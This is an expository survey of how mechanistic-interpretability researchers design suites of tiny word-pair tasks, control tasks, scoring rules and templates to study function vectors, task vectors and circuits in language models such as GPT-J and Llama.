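# Suites of small synthetic tasks for studying language-model mechanisms, with their control tasks and chance baselines

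## What a suite of small tasks is for

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. Researchers who study language models in this way often test a claim on a suite: a collection of dozens of very small tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, translating one word or picking an item from a list, which they run with the same prompts, scoring and measurements throughout. A prompt for the antonym task can be as short as this:

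> big → small, hot → cold, early → late, clean →

The three solved pairs are demonstrations that show the model which task the researcher wants. "Clean" is the query, and the correct output is "dirty". The arrows and commas around the words make up the template. An input together with its correct output ("clean" and "dirty") is an item.

A language model handles this text as a string of tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In next-token prediction, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters that is used throughout this literature, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If "dirty" gets the highest probability, the model has solved the item. Its parameters stay fixed, so it has to pick up the task of producing opposites from the demonstrations. Researchers call this in-context learning.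 Two demonstrations can be enough. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example of a model that continues "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow".

### What a researcher can reach inside the model

The models in question are transformers, which keep a vector for each token position and update it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. An attention head is one of many small components in each layer. As Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, puts it in plain terms, a head reads information from other token positions and adds a vector to the residual stream. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so 448 heads in total. At the last token of the prompt, the update in layer $\ell$ is

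$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a_{\ell j}$ is the contribution of head $j$, and $m_\ell$ comes from a block that works on one position at a time. The sum matters for everything that follows. Because each head's contribution is a separate term, a researcher can lift it out, average it over many prompts, or add it to a different prompt altogether.

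Activation patching uses this directly. The researcher records a component's output in one run of the model and inserts it into another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) illustrates the method with a matched pair of prompts. The clean prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", while the corrupted one pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". Both end with the query "clean". The corrupted prompt keeps the template and the output words but removes the relation between inputs and outputs. If a head's output from clean runs raises the probability of "dirty" in the corrupted run, that output carries information about the relation.

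Ablation works in the other direction: the researcher removes or replaces part of the model's internal activity and checks whether performance drops. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tried replacing a head's output with zeros, with the output of another randomly chosen head, and with its own average over the task data. They preferred the average because zeros can push the model into states unlike those in normal use, but their findings held under all three methods.

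### Why the tasks are tiny, and why there are many

The answer to a tiny task is one token or a few, starting right after the prompt, so researchers can measure success with one probability at one position. Hendel and colleagues limited their 18 tasks to single-token answers for this reason, and other groups score only the first token of a longer answer. Researchers also know the correct output in advance, which is rarely true of free text. Matched pairs like the hot/house pair above are easy to make in bulk when an item is two words long, but doing the same to a paragraph of reasoning would change many things at once.

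Using several tasks helps distinguish attention heads with a general role from those specific to one task. A head that matters only for antonyms may encode something about opposites, but one that also matters for capital cities and past tenses is a candidate for a general mechanism, since these tasks share little beyond the need to infer a mapping from demonstrations.

Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism found on small tasks with one-word answers may not extend to harder uses of in-context learning, such as arithmetic reasoning problems.

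Collections of small tasks predate their use in studying language-model mechanisms. Word-analogy sets tested whether a constant difference between word vectors captures a relation, so that the step from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" to "queen". Linguistic probing tasks tested whether a small classifier could recover a property such as tense or number from a model's internal vectors. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) gave models a few input-output pairs and had them write the instruction linking the pairs, whereas earlier work had mostly tested whether models could carry out the task on a new input. Current suites again test whether models can carry out the task, but they keep the format of short pairs with a hidden rule and reuse some of the data.

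### Function vectors: the model use of a suite

The clearest example of what a suite makes possible is the procedure in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, for which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 40 tasks, most with one- or two-word inputs. They began with a crude experiment, averaging GPT-J's whole residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts and adding that average, at layer 12, to prompts that contained a query but no demonstrations. GPT-J then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Something in the average evidently encoded the task, and the rest of the procedure narrows down which attention heads contributed it.

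It begins with a mean for every head on every task. For task $t$, the researchers take a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly, and average the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Then they build uninformative prompts, which keep the template and the words but shuffle the outputs so that no consistent relation remains. Call one such prompt $\tilde{p}$, with correct answer $y$ for its query, and write $f(\tilde{p})[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$. The researchers run $\tilde{p}$ twice, once untouched and once with the head's output replaced by its mean from the good prompts. The gain in probability is the head's causal indirect effect:

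$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

If the untouched run gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 and the patched run gives it 0.14, the effect is 0.04. The subtraction is needed because a model can sometimes guess the task from the words alone, so the untouched probability is often well above zero.

Averaging over the 25 uninformative prompts of task $t$ gives the head's mean effect on that task, $E_t$. Averaging those means over all $n$ tasks in the suite gives the average indirect effect:

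$$E_t = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_i), \qquad \mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n}{n}$$

The top heads on this ranking form a set $\mathcal{A}$. Todd and colleagues took ten for GPT-J, since for most tasks further heads added little, and 100 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of those heads' mean outputs on that task:

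$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The whole suite determines which heads go into the sum, and their contributions come from the single task.

To test a function vector, the researchers add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way up the model. On six representative tasks, prompts without demonstrations gave GPT-J an average accuracy of 5.5%. With the function vector it reached 57.5%, against 9.5% for the cruder average of the whole residual stream. Llama 2 went from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. (Dropping that filter changed the results little.)

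The mean over six tasks doesn't show how widely the results vary. In GPT-J, the vector for capital cities worked on 83.2% of queries, and the one for past tenses worked on 19.7%. On a few other tasks, including synonyms, the vector had hardly any effect.

The antonym task also helps show that a function vector is more than a constant offset between word vectors, like those in the word analogies. To turn "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", a constant offset $v$ would have to satisfy both $\mathbf{w}_{big} + v = \mathbf{w}_{small}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{small} + v = \mathbf{w}_{big}$. Adding these equations gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would do nothing. Yet one antonym vector works in both directions. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors lose nearly all their effect when added in late layers, where a plain offset should still work. Both results support their conclusion that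 the vector triggers a computation in later layers and does not itself contain the answer.

### The ranking depends on the suite

The average indirect effect gives every task the same weight, so the choice of tasks affects which heads look important. In an invented suite of 18 tasks, three of them translation, suppose head A has an effect of 0.04 on every task, while head B has an effect of 0.20 on the translation tasks and none on the others. B's average is 0.6/18, or about 0.033, so A ranks higher. If nine of the non-translation tasks are removed, A's average stays at 0.04 but B's doubles to about 0.067, so B ranks higher even though the model hasn't changed. Gaps of this size matter in practice, because the strongest head in GPT-J averages only about 0.053.

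The suite can also differ from model to model. Todd and colleagues ranked heads only on abstractive tasks, whose answers do not appear in the prompt. For each model, they used only the tasks where the model beat the majority baseline when given ten demonstrations. This baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer. For GPT-J, 18 tasks qualified.

This probably doesn't matter much for their result within their own suite, because the heads with large effects were fairly consistent from task to task. The vectors also worked on many extractive tasks, where the model selects an answer from the prompt, even though none of those tasks were used in the ranking.

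Results from outside that suite are less consistent. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied addition in which every answer is one too high, and found a set of heads that did not overlap with the function-vector heads. It also used a different search method, so the change of task may not fully explain the lack of overlap. Wang found a group of heads that worked against the correct answer when a model labelled pairs of digits by a hidden rule. Removing the same heads on an antonym task lowered the correct answer's raw score by 1.56, so they had been helping there. Wang did not select heads by average indirect effect, but the result points to a weakness of any average over tasks, since help on one task and harm on another can cancel.

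A suite also needs more than one prompt format to show whether a result depends on the format. Opiełka and colleagues averaged over 21 datasets, made from seven relations in three formats, and found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

Yin and Steinhardt guarded against one form of the problem by ranking heads on 26 tasks and measuring how much ablating them hurt performance on 19 others. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead located heads separately for each task. This avoids the averaging but provides no direct evidence that one set of heads serves many tasks.

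Yin and Steinhardt also showed that a paper's task suite determines what it means by "in-context learning." An older measure compares a model's prediction error early and late in a long stretch of ordinary text. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In models above 345 million parameters, removing these heads worsened the older measure more than removing function-vector heads did, while removing function-vector heads did more harm to accuracy on the small tasks.

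### Three kinds of control task

A control task is one that researchers add to rule out a rival explanation of the main result. Researchers in this field use the term in three ways, and a low score means something different in each.

A behavioural control tests what the model can do. If a model fails at antonyms but capitalises words correctly in the same template, the template is unlikely to be the cause of the failure. The researcher still has to find out why the model failed, because a low score only describes its output.

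A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as part of speech, from a model's activations. A flexible probe may simply memorise which label goes with each word. In a probe control, the researcher gives each word a random label and trains the probe again to check for this, hoping for low accuracy. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

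An intervention control is a task that should not depend on the ablated heads, used to check the ablation for side effects. If performance on that task collapses too, the ablation may have damaged the model generally, and the drop on the main task is weak evidence for a specific mechanism. A different kind of comparison keeps the main task but ablates other heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) ablates an equal number of random heads, and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) ablates the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers.

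*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports that translation accuracy falls when researchers ablate either function-vector heads or a separate group called concept induction heads. Translation needs both groups, so accuracy alone can't distinguish their roles. Patching heads from one translation prompt into another shows that function-vector heads can change the language of the output word, while concept induction heads can change its meaning.

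## Choosing the tasks and building the items

Before ranking heads or extracting a vector, a researcher has to decide which tasks go into the suite and which word pairs go into each task. These decisions affect the scores and sometimes the conclusions, though papers mostly describe them in appendices.

### Which tasks go in

The broadest division is between abstractive and extractive tasks. Antonyms and capital cities are abstractive, since the model has to supply the answer from what it learned in training. For their extractive tasks, Todd and colleagues wrote lists of three or five words. The model has to pick the word in a given position or the only word of a given kind, such as one fruit among animals. They also adapted CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for finding names in text, so that the model has to copy the person, place or organisation in a sentence. They kept only sentences with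 a single name of the relevant kind, so that each had only one right answer.

A model can fail the two types for different reasons. If it gets a capital city wrong, it may never have learned the fact. If it picks the wrong word from a list, it has probably misread the rule or lost track of the position. But the two types overlap. Todd and colleagues class a multiple-choice task as abstractive even though its answer is the letter of an option in the prompt. In a sentiment task, too, both possible labels have usually appeared in the demonstrations.

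Abstractive tasks fall into rough families. Lexical tasks link words by meaning, such as antonyms or translations. Factual tasks map a name to something associated with it, such as an athlete to a sport. Morphological tasks change a word's grammatical form ("go" to "went"), and character-level tasks work on letters, for example by capitalising a word or giving the next letter of the alphabet. The families place different demands on a model, which has to memorise each country's capital separately but can form most plurals by rule. A suite can lean towards one family, as in Todd and colleagues' summary list, where nine of the 24 abstractive tasks are factual.

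Tasks within a family can also differ a lot in difficulty, so a reversed task is not interchangeable with the original. In Hendel and colleagues' suite, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model gave the next letter correctly 94% of the time but the previous letter only 50% of the time.

Pairs of tasks with the same inputs and different outputs also let researchers test whether a task vector or the demonstrations in a prompt have more influence on the output, which tasks with different inputs would not allow. Hendel and colleagues obtained a task vector by taking the model's whole residual stream at one intermediate layer, at the final arrow of a prompt with demonstrations. They then wrote it over the same position in a prompt that contained only a new query. Across their models, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations give. To compare the two influences,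 they showed a model verbs with their past tenses while inserting the vector for "-ing" forms, and the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the demonstrations were of picking the last list item and the vector was for picking the first, the model followed the vector 78% of the time.

### Near-duplicates and averages

Near-copies of a task are less useful. Todd and colleagues' list tasks come in three-word and five-word versions, so the same selection rule can enter the suite twice, and a plain average then gives it double weight. Near-copies also make a suite look larger than it is. If $m$ tasks have equally variable scores and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$, their average is about as precise as the average of

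$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tasks. Six variants with a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure) would count for $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.8) = 1.2$ tasks.

Some evidence suggests that related tasks also overlap inside the model. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, learned a separate weighting of attention heads for each task and found that similar tasks tended to share their important heads while dissimilar tasks did not. Near-copies of a task would therefore also bias a ranking of heads toward the ones they share.

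One remedy is to average within each family first and then across families. This makes little difference for Hendel and colleagues' suite, which is fairly balanced, with six algorithmic tasks and four tasks in each of the other three families. Calculated from their per-task results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the mean accuracy with demonstrations is 0.87 over tasks and 0.86 over families. The correction would matter a lot in a suite where one family supplies half the tasks and behaves differently from the rest.

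### The antonym task, step by step

The antonym task of Todd and colleagues shows that even a simple list of word pairs involves selection. They started from a dataset of antonyms and synonyms that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2017, and pooled its adjective, noun and verb pairs from all the published splits. The task therefore has the same mix of word classes as the source, and it leaves out opposites outside those three classes, such as the prepositions "above" and "below".

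The next step was to remove duplicate entries, because otherwise the same pair could appear both as a demonstration and as the query, and the model could copy the answer. Removing exact duplicates still leaves reversed pairs in the data. If "big → small" and "small → big" are both present, a demonstration of one reveals the answer to the other.

Then they kept only pairs in which each word is a single token. This makes scoring simple, but it removes rare and long words, because tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give whole tokens mainly to frequent strings. It probably also removes many opposites that English forms with a prefix, such as "symmetrical" and "asymmetrical". The remaining pairs tend to be everyday words like "hot" and "cold", which have presumably appeared together many times in a model's training data.

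A single-token filter can determine which models a study covers, because each model family has its own tokenizer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the addition task in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* on only one of their three models, because the other two models' tokenizers split most two- and three-digit numbers into multiple tokens.

Many words have several opposites. The source dataset listed both "difficult" and "complex" for "simple", for example. In such cases Todd and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with ten solved examples and checked its answer by hand before keeping it. Each input therefore has one official answer, and a model that produces another valid antonym is marked wrong. The official answers also reflect which antonyms GPT-4 tends to choose, which may favour models trained on similar text. The manual check, as they describe it, covered only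 these ambiguous words, so any errors in the unambiguous pairs would have remained.

The finished task has 2,398 pairs. It is best treated as a sample of common words with one dominant opposite, and scores on it are probably higher than on antonyms in general. This bias affects comparisons between conditions less, because a model that answers "complex" when the listed answer is "difficult" will tend to be marked wrong both with and without a function vector. The main evaluation also leaves out queries that the model gets wrong with ten demonstrations.

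The same steps left 2,881 synonym pairs. Counting only one answer as correct is probably harsher for synonyms, because most words have more acceptable synonyms than antonyms. This may partly explain why function vectors had hardly any effect on the synonym task.

(The translation tasks went through a similar process, with an extra filter for cognates.)

### Facts that a language model wrote

For several other tasks, Todd and colleagues had ChatGPT write the items. It supplied countries with their capitals (197 pairs) and currencies, as well as verbs with their past tenses, which the researchers then corrected by hand. For the Park-Country task, which pairs national parks with their countries, ChatGPT tended to make up parks, so the researchers had to check the facts in the list.

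An invented park is worse than an ordinary wrong answer because its name can hint at the country it is paired with. If ChatGPT had made up a "Black Forest Highlands National Park" and paired it with Germany, a model could answer "Germany" from the words "Black Forest" and be credited with recalling a fact, even though the park doesn't exist.

Checking by hand removes false items, but it can't add items that ChatGPT never generated. The remaining parks are likely to be well-known ones that other language models can also recall. Todd and colleagues' second park task, which pairs American parks with their states, avoids this problem because its items come from Wikipedia's list of official units.

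Hendel and colleagues took their factual items from an existing research dataset and generated their letter tasks with a program. An advantage of character-level tasks is that a correct program guarantees correct answers. Task descriptions can still be wrong, though. In Hendel and colleagues' full task table, the entry for matching a place to its continent has a correct example, "Paris → Europe", but the description is for a different task, naming a person's native language. The released data is a safer guide than the table for anyone reusing the suite.

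### How many items a task needs

A prompt with ten demonstrations and a query uses 11 different items, so a task needs at least 11. Averaging over many different prompts requires far more, which some tasks can't provide. A next-letter task has only 25 pairs (26 if "z" leads back to "a"), and a country task has about 200.

The number of queries also determines how precise a score is. For a model with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent queries, the 95% margin of error is roughly

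$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way for 50 queries, 6 points for 197 and under 2 points for 2,398. In practice the margins are wider, because researchers evaluate on only some of a dataset's items and build demonstrations from the rest.

Fifty queries are enough to show that a vector raises accuracy from 5% to 60%, but detecting a five-point difference between two vectors on a single task requires more. Averaging over many tasks makes such a difference easier to detect.

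### Scoring an answer

Todd and colleagues test function vectors on short prompts and count an answer as correct if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the official answer. This checks the whole answer only when it is a single token, so a wrong answer can be counted as correct when the official one is longer. For example, the capital of Haiti is Port-au-Prince and the capital of Mauritius is Port Louis. If the tokenizer makes "Port" the first token of both names, a model that was about to answer "Port Louis" for Haiti is marked correct.

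First-token scoring doesn't suit ordinary sentences, where the answer may come a few words later. For prompts such as "When I think of clean, I usually", Todd and colleagues generated five tokens (ten for capital cities) and searched them for the official answer. A plain substring search would accept "incorrect" where the answer is "correct", an especially bad mistake in an antonym task. It also counts answers that appear for other reasons. Given "If you ever travel to Italy, you have to visit" and the same sentence for other countries, GPT-J named the capital 23.2% of the time without any function vector, presumably because travel advice often mentions capitals.

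Exact match is stricter because the complete output has to equal the official answer. It still doesn't show how the model produced that answer. If a past-tense task contains "put → put", a model that copies its input passes that item. Like first-token scoring, exact match rejects "complex" as the antonym of "simple" when the official answer is "difficult".

None of these rules works for a task like rewriting a sentence in a different style, which has no single right answer. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) used a language model as a judge to mark each answer from 0 to 10 for format and again for correctness. The format mark was meant to ignore errors of substance, so a model that labels a fact "Opinion" should still score well on format. The correctness mark is supposed to catch that error, but it is only as reliable as the judge. Tikhonov and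 colleagues warn that such a judge can be biased and that its marks are hard to compare with the accuracies in other papers.

### Choosing a template

By default, Todd and colleagues put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, on separate lines. Hendel and colleagues put an arrow between the input and output. The choice of template matters because it determines the last token of the prompt, where researchers usually read and change activations.

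To test how much this matters, Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors with their default template and added them to GPT-J on prompts written in 20 other templates. Some of these replaced "Q:" and "A:" with pairs like "Input:" and "Output:" or "x:" and "f(x):", and others changed the spacing or the marks between items. Each average below covers the same six tasks.

| GPT-J accuracy | Default template | 20 other templates |
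|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5.5 ± 0.8% | 6.2 ± 4.3% |
| No demonstrations, with function vector | 57.5 ± 1.7% | 40.0 ± 16.7% |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 39.1 ± 1.2% | 32.3 ± 12.8% |
| Shuffled demonstrations, with function vector | 90.8 ± 0.9% | 76.2 ± 13.8% |

Todd and colleagues describe the performance as similar despite the higher variance, which seems a little generous given that accuracy without demonstrations fell by 17.5 points. Their main claim still holds, because the vector helps a great deal under templates it didn't come from. But the small error bars in the default column reflect only variation across random seeds, not across templates.

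The effect of a template also depends on the task. Todd and colleagues tried five ordinary sentences as templates. With the past-tense vector, GPT-J scored between 49.3% and 67.2% on four of them but only 16.1% on "When I think of x, I usually". That template was also the worst of the five for plurals and French translation, but it was the second best for antonyms, at 61.1%. A researcher who compares tasks under a single template therefore can't tell whether a low score comes from a hard task or from a template that doesn't suit it.

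The safest approach is to run every task under several templates and report the spread of results. If that isn't feasible, a pilot on a few tasks from different families would at least show whether the ranking of tasks changes across templates.

### Suites of different sizes

| Suite | Tasks | Source of the items | Scoring | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | 18 in four families | Programs, public word lists, an existing fact dataset | Single-token answers | Testing whether one vector can replace the demonstrations |
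| Todd and colleagues | Over 40 | Published datasets, Wikipedia, ChatGPT lists | Mostly first token | Ranking heads and building function vectors |
| Park and colleagues | 57 (29 abstractive, 28 extractive) | The public repository of Todd and colleagues | Accuracy | Comparing ways to adapt a model to a task |
| Tikhonov and colleagues | 3,096 with 30 pairs each | Language models | Marks from a language-model judge | Testing task vectors on a wide range of tasks |

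The 57-task version is Todd and colleagues' suite as it stands in their public repository. Park and colleagues chose it partly because it contains closely related and contrasting variants. On Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy over the 57 tasks was 9.9% without demonstrations and 76.8% with ten. Function vectors reached 33.2%, and the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues reached 59.1%. Park and colleagues' own method, which trains its head weights separately on each task, reached 90.0%. All tasks are weighted equally, so the 28 extractive tasks make up nearly half the weight in each average.

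QuiteAFew, the dataset of Tikhonov and colleagues, is on a different scale, with at least 92,880 input-output pairs for 3,096 instructions. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs that an OpenAI model had written. Qwen 2.5, another language model, then selected the instructions for which one could write at least 30 clearly different inputs with checkable answers. It rejected "Find a good restaurant near the given address" because the answer depends on outside data and personal taste, and it rejected naming the largest city on a continent because there are too few continents. Two Qwen models wrote the pairs for the instructions that passed, and the paper describes no manual check of them.

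(Tikhonov and colleagues' own comparison of suites credits Hendel and colleagues with 11 tasks. That is the number in the sample table in the body of the older paper, and the full suite has 18.)

Each task had ten trials, each using seven pairs as demonstrations and an eighth as the query. On Llama 3 8B, task vectors worked best around layer 15 of 32, which fits earlier findings that middle layers matter most. Even there, the average correctness score stayed below 3 out of 10. Format scores were consistently higher. The vectors did well on some tasks, such as translating a sentence into French or labelling "World Cup football results" as sports, but hardly helped on others that the model could do with demonstrations. When asked to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, for example, the model with a task vector listed the three words in different orders.

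### Breadth against clean items

A low mark in QuiteAFew may come from a faulty pair, a mistake by the judge, a model that cannot do the task, or a vector that carries too little information. Comparing the vector with full demonstrations, as Tikhonov and colleagues did, helps show whether the model can do the task. Each task has only ten marked answers, so its individual result is rough, and the dataset is better suited to statements about broad types of task.

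To find out why task vectors failed, Tikhonov and colleagues used a small, clean task of their own. The model had to read a description of a car and write its colour, city and model name in JSON, with each value designed to be a single token. They compared one ordinary task vector, inserted just before the output began, with a series of vectors taken from matching points inside a demonstration's output. Over 100 test cases, the average probability of the right colour was 0.02 with no vector, 0.02 with the single vector and 0.61 with the series. For the city, the probabilities were 0.54, 0.55 and 0.93. They conclude that complex tasks rely on several vectors, each for one subtask.

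The results for the values are better evidence than the results for the field names, because the colours and cities differed between demonstration and query, so a prediction copied from the demonstration would have been wrong. The series also raised the probability of the field name "color" from 0.00 to 0.81, but the vector came from a point in the demonstration where "color" was the next word, so it may have carried that prediction directly. The comparison between the series and the single vector isn't quite even, since the series supplies a new vector right before each word the model has to predict, while the single vector acts once at the start.

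The wide suite was good for showing that single vectors often fail, but the narrow task was much better for suggesting why. A few dozen tasks with clean items are probably more useful than thousands with noisy ones for supporting a claim about a mechanism, but a few dozen word-pair tasks are too narrow to show how widely the mechanism applies, however clean they are.

### What counts as one task

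All of this assumes that a researcher knows where one task ends and another begins. Rai and colleagues put that assumption to the test using circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that roughly preserves the model's behaviour on a dataset when the researcher ablates everything else. They studied four tasks, none of which uses demonstrations in the style of the word-pair suites:

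- completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- recalling which object is in which box
- adding numbers
- continuing a repeated sequence of names

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some changed the complexity (three names in place of two), some the syntax (which name comes first, or which box the question is about), and some the domain ("Person X" for "Mary"). For each variant they located a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. The measure of success is faithfulness:

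$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the raw scores of the right answer and a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated one.

Rai and colleagues then tried each circuit on other variants of the same task. Across three models, circuits carried over in both directions in 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did. Faithfulness sometimes dropped a lot. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

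The variants differ in more than wording, so the figure of fewer than half isn't a failure rate for rephrasing alone. Rai and colleagues use a strict test, counting any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, even if the circuit still works fairly well. The count also has the near-duplicate problem described earlier in this section. The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, partly because asking about eight different positions creates 28 pairs in a single model.

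| Task | Pairs | Circuits carry over both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Names ("gave a drink to") | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 (28%) |
| Addition | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Giving the four tasks equal weight raises the share from 32% to about 50%. The more robust finding is that variants of the repeated-sequence task seem to share a mechanism, while variants of the names task often don't.

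Pooling the variants into one dataset would not reveal the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal parts, they got a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit that works on a whole dataset can therefore combine two largely unrelated mechanisms.

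Some tasks in the word-pair suites also mix different kinds of items. Todd and colleagues' next-item task combines weekdays, months, letters and numbers, and their antonym task combines adjectives, nouns and verbs. Averaging a head's output over 100 such prompts could blend several mechanisms, although the circuit results don't show that it does.

Defining a task by its input-output relation is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. Claims about mechanisms need a narrower definition, at least at first, that covers one relation, in one template, on one kind of input. Variants can then count as the same task once a vector, a set of heads or a circuit from one of them works on the others. By that standard, the "Q:/A:" and "Input:/Output:" versions of a word-pair task are close to one task for GPT-J's function vectors, which transfer between them with some loss. Open-ended and multiple-choice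 versions seem more like two tasks, because Opiełka and colleagues found nearly orthogonal function vectors for them.

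## Word-level translation tasks

Single-word translation suits a narrow definition of a task well because the relation is simple and, unlike in most other word-pair tasks, a researcher can change either the concept or the output language while keeping the other fixed. For example, "dog", "chien" and "Hund" share a meaning but differ in spelling and language.

Wrong answers are also easier to interpret. If a model has to translate "dog" into French and answers "Hund" (German for "dog"), it has found the right concept but used the wrong language. If it answers "chat" (cat), the language is right and the concept is wrong. If it answers "dog", it has probably copied the input.

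Copying is a serious rival explanation for correct answers because models often repeat the query. When Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J the query "Sunday" with no demonstrations, it answered "Sunday", and it also repeated "December" and "z". In a well-built translation task, copying the query does not count as a correct answer.

### Building the word pairs

Todd and colleagues took their word pairs from bilingual dictionaries that Conneau and colleagues published in 2017. They merged the training and test splits and removed cognates, which are words in different languages that share an origin and often look alike. This left 4,705 pairs for English to French, 5,154 for English to German and 5,200 for English to Spanish.

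The description doesn't say how similar two words had to be to count as cognates. A filter based on spelling would rule out copying more reliably than one based on shared origin. "Water" and the German "Wasser" share an origin, but copying "water" gives the wrong answer. "Sandwich" is a loanword in French, so it isn't strictly a cognate, yet copying it gives the right answer.

A single word without context often has several valid translations. The Spanish data paired "answer" with both "respuesta" (the noun) and "contestar" (the verb), and Todd and colleagues used GPT-4 to choose one, as they did for antonyms. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) accept all valid translations. They look up a concept in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and add up the probabilities of the first tokens of every word it lists. For "shop" in French, these words include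 "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce". Suppose a model gives "boutique" a probability of 0.35 and "magasin" 0.30. If only "magasin" counts as correct, the model fails the item, even though it gives these two valid translations a total probability of 0.65.

Scoring only the top answer can also hide a partial effect. Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J translated "wolf" incorrectly with the English-French function vector, but that the vector still raised the probabilities of several plausible answers.

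Another problem is that words in different languages can share a first token. For example, "photograph" and the French "photographier" both begin with the token "photo", so if a model's next token is "photo", the researcher can't tell which language it is about to use. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, dropped such words. Dumas and colleagues were stricter because their experiments compare two concepts in several languages at once. They required that no first token appear in more than one of the sets of words they were tracking.

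Using languages with different scripts removes most of this overlap but can make tokenization worse. Wendler and colleagues started from Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, then translated them into other languages. The table gives the words they could use for tasks within one language.

| Language | Words | Single-token words |
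|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| Russian | 115 | 15 (13%) |
| German | 104 | 45 (43%) |
| French | 56 | 31 (55%) |

French lost by far the most words, and most of the extra losses are probably due to its overlap with English spelling. Russian words in Cyrillic can't share a token with their English versions, so the Russian losses must have other causes, including a second filter that removed a word if the program translated it differently in a sentence. With only 56 French words left, an accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with about one point for the 4,705 pairs of Todd and colleagues.

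For words with more than one token, Wendler and colleagues counted every token that could begin the word, so the probability of "flower" includes "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a leading space. This covers unusual ways of splitting the word, but "f" could also begin "five" or "forest". The same problem occurs in Chinese, where a model can write a character as a series of bytes and thousands of characters share the same first byte. The totals are best treated as rough upper estimates of the probability of the intended word.

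### When cognates stay in

A small invented English-French task shows how much cognates can matter:

> table → table, orange → orange, village → village, photograph → photographier, dog → chien, house → maison, tree → arbre, milk → lait, wolf → loup, bread → pain

A model that can't translate into French and copies every input gets three of the ten word pairs right under exact match. If the scoring counts only the first token, and the tokenizer starts both "photograph" and "photographier" with "photo", the model gets four right. It gets none of the six pairs whose words don't look alike, but its 40% overall accuracy could easily be mistaken for a weak ability to translate.

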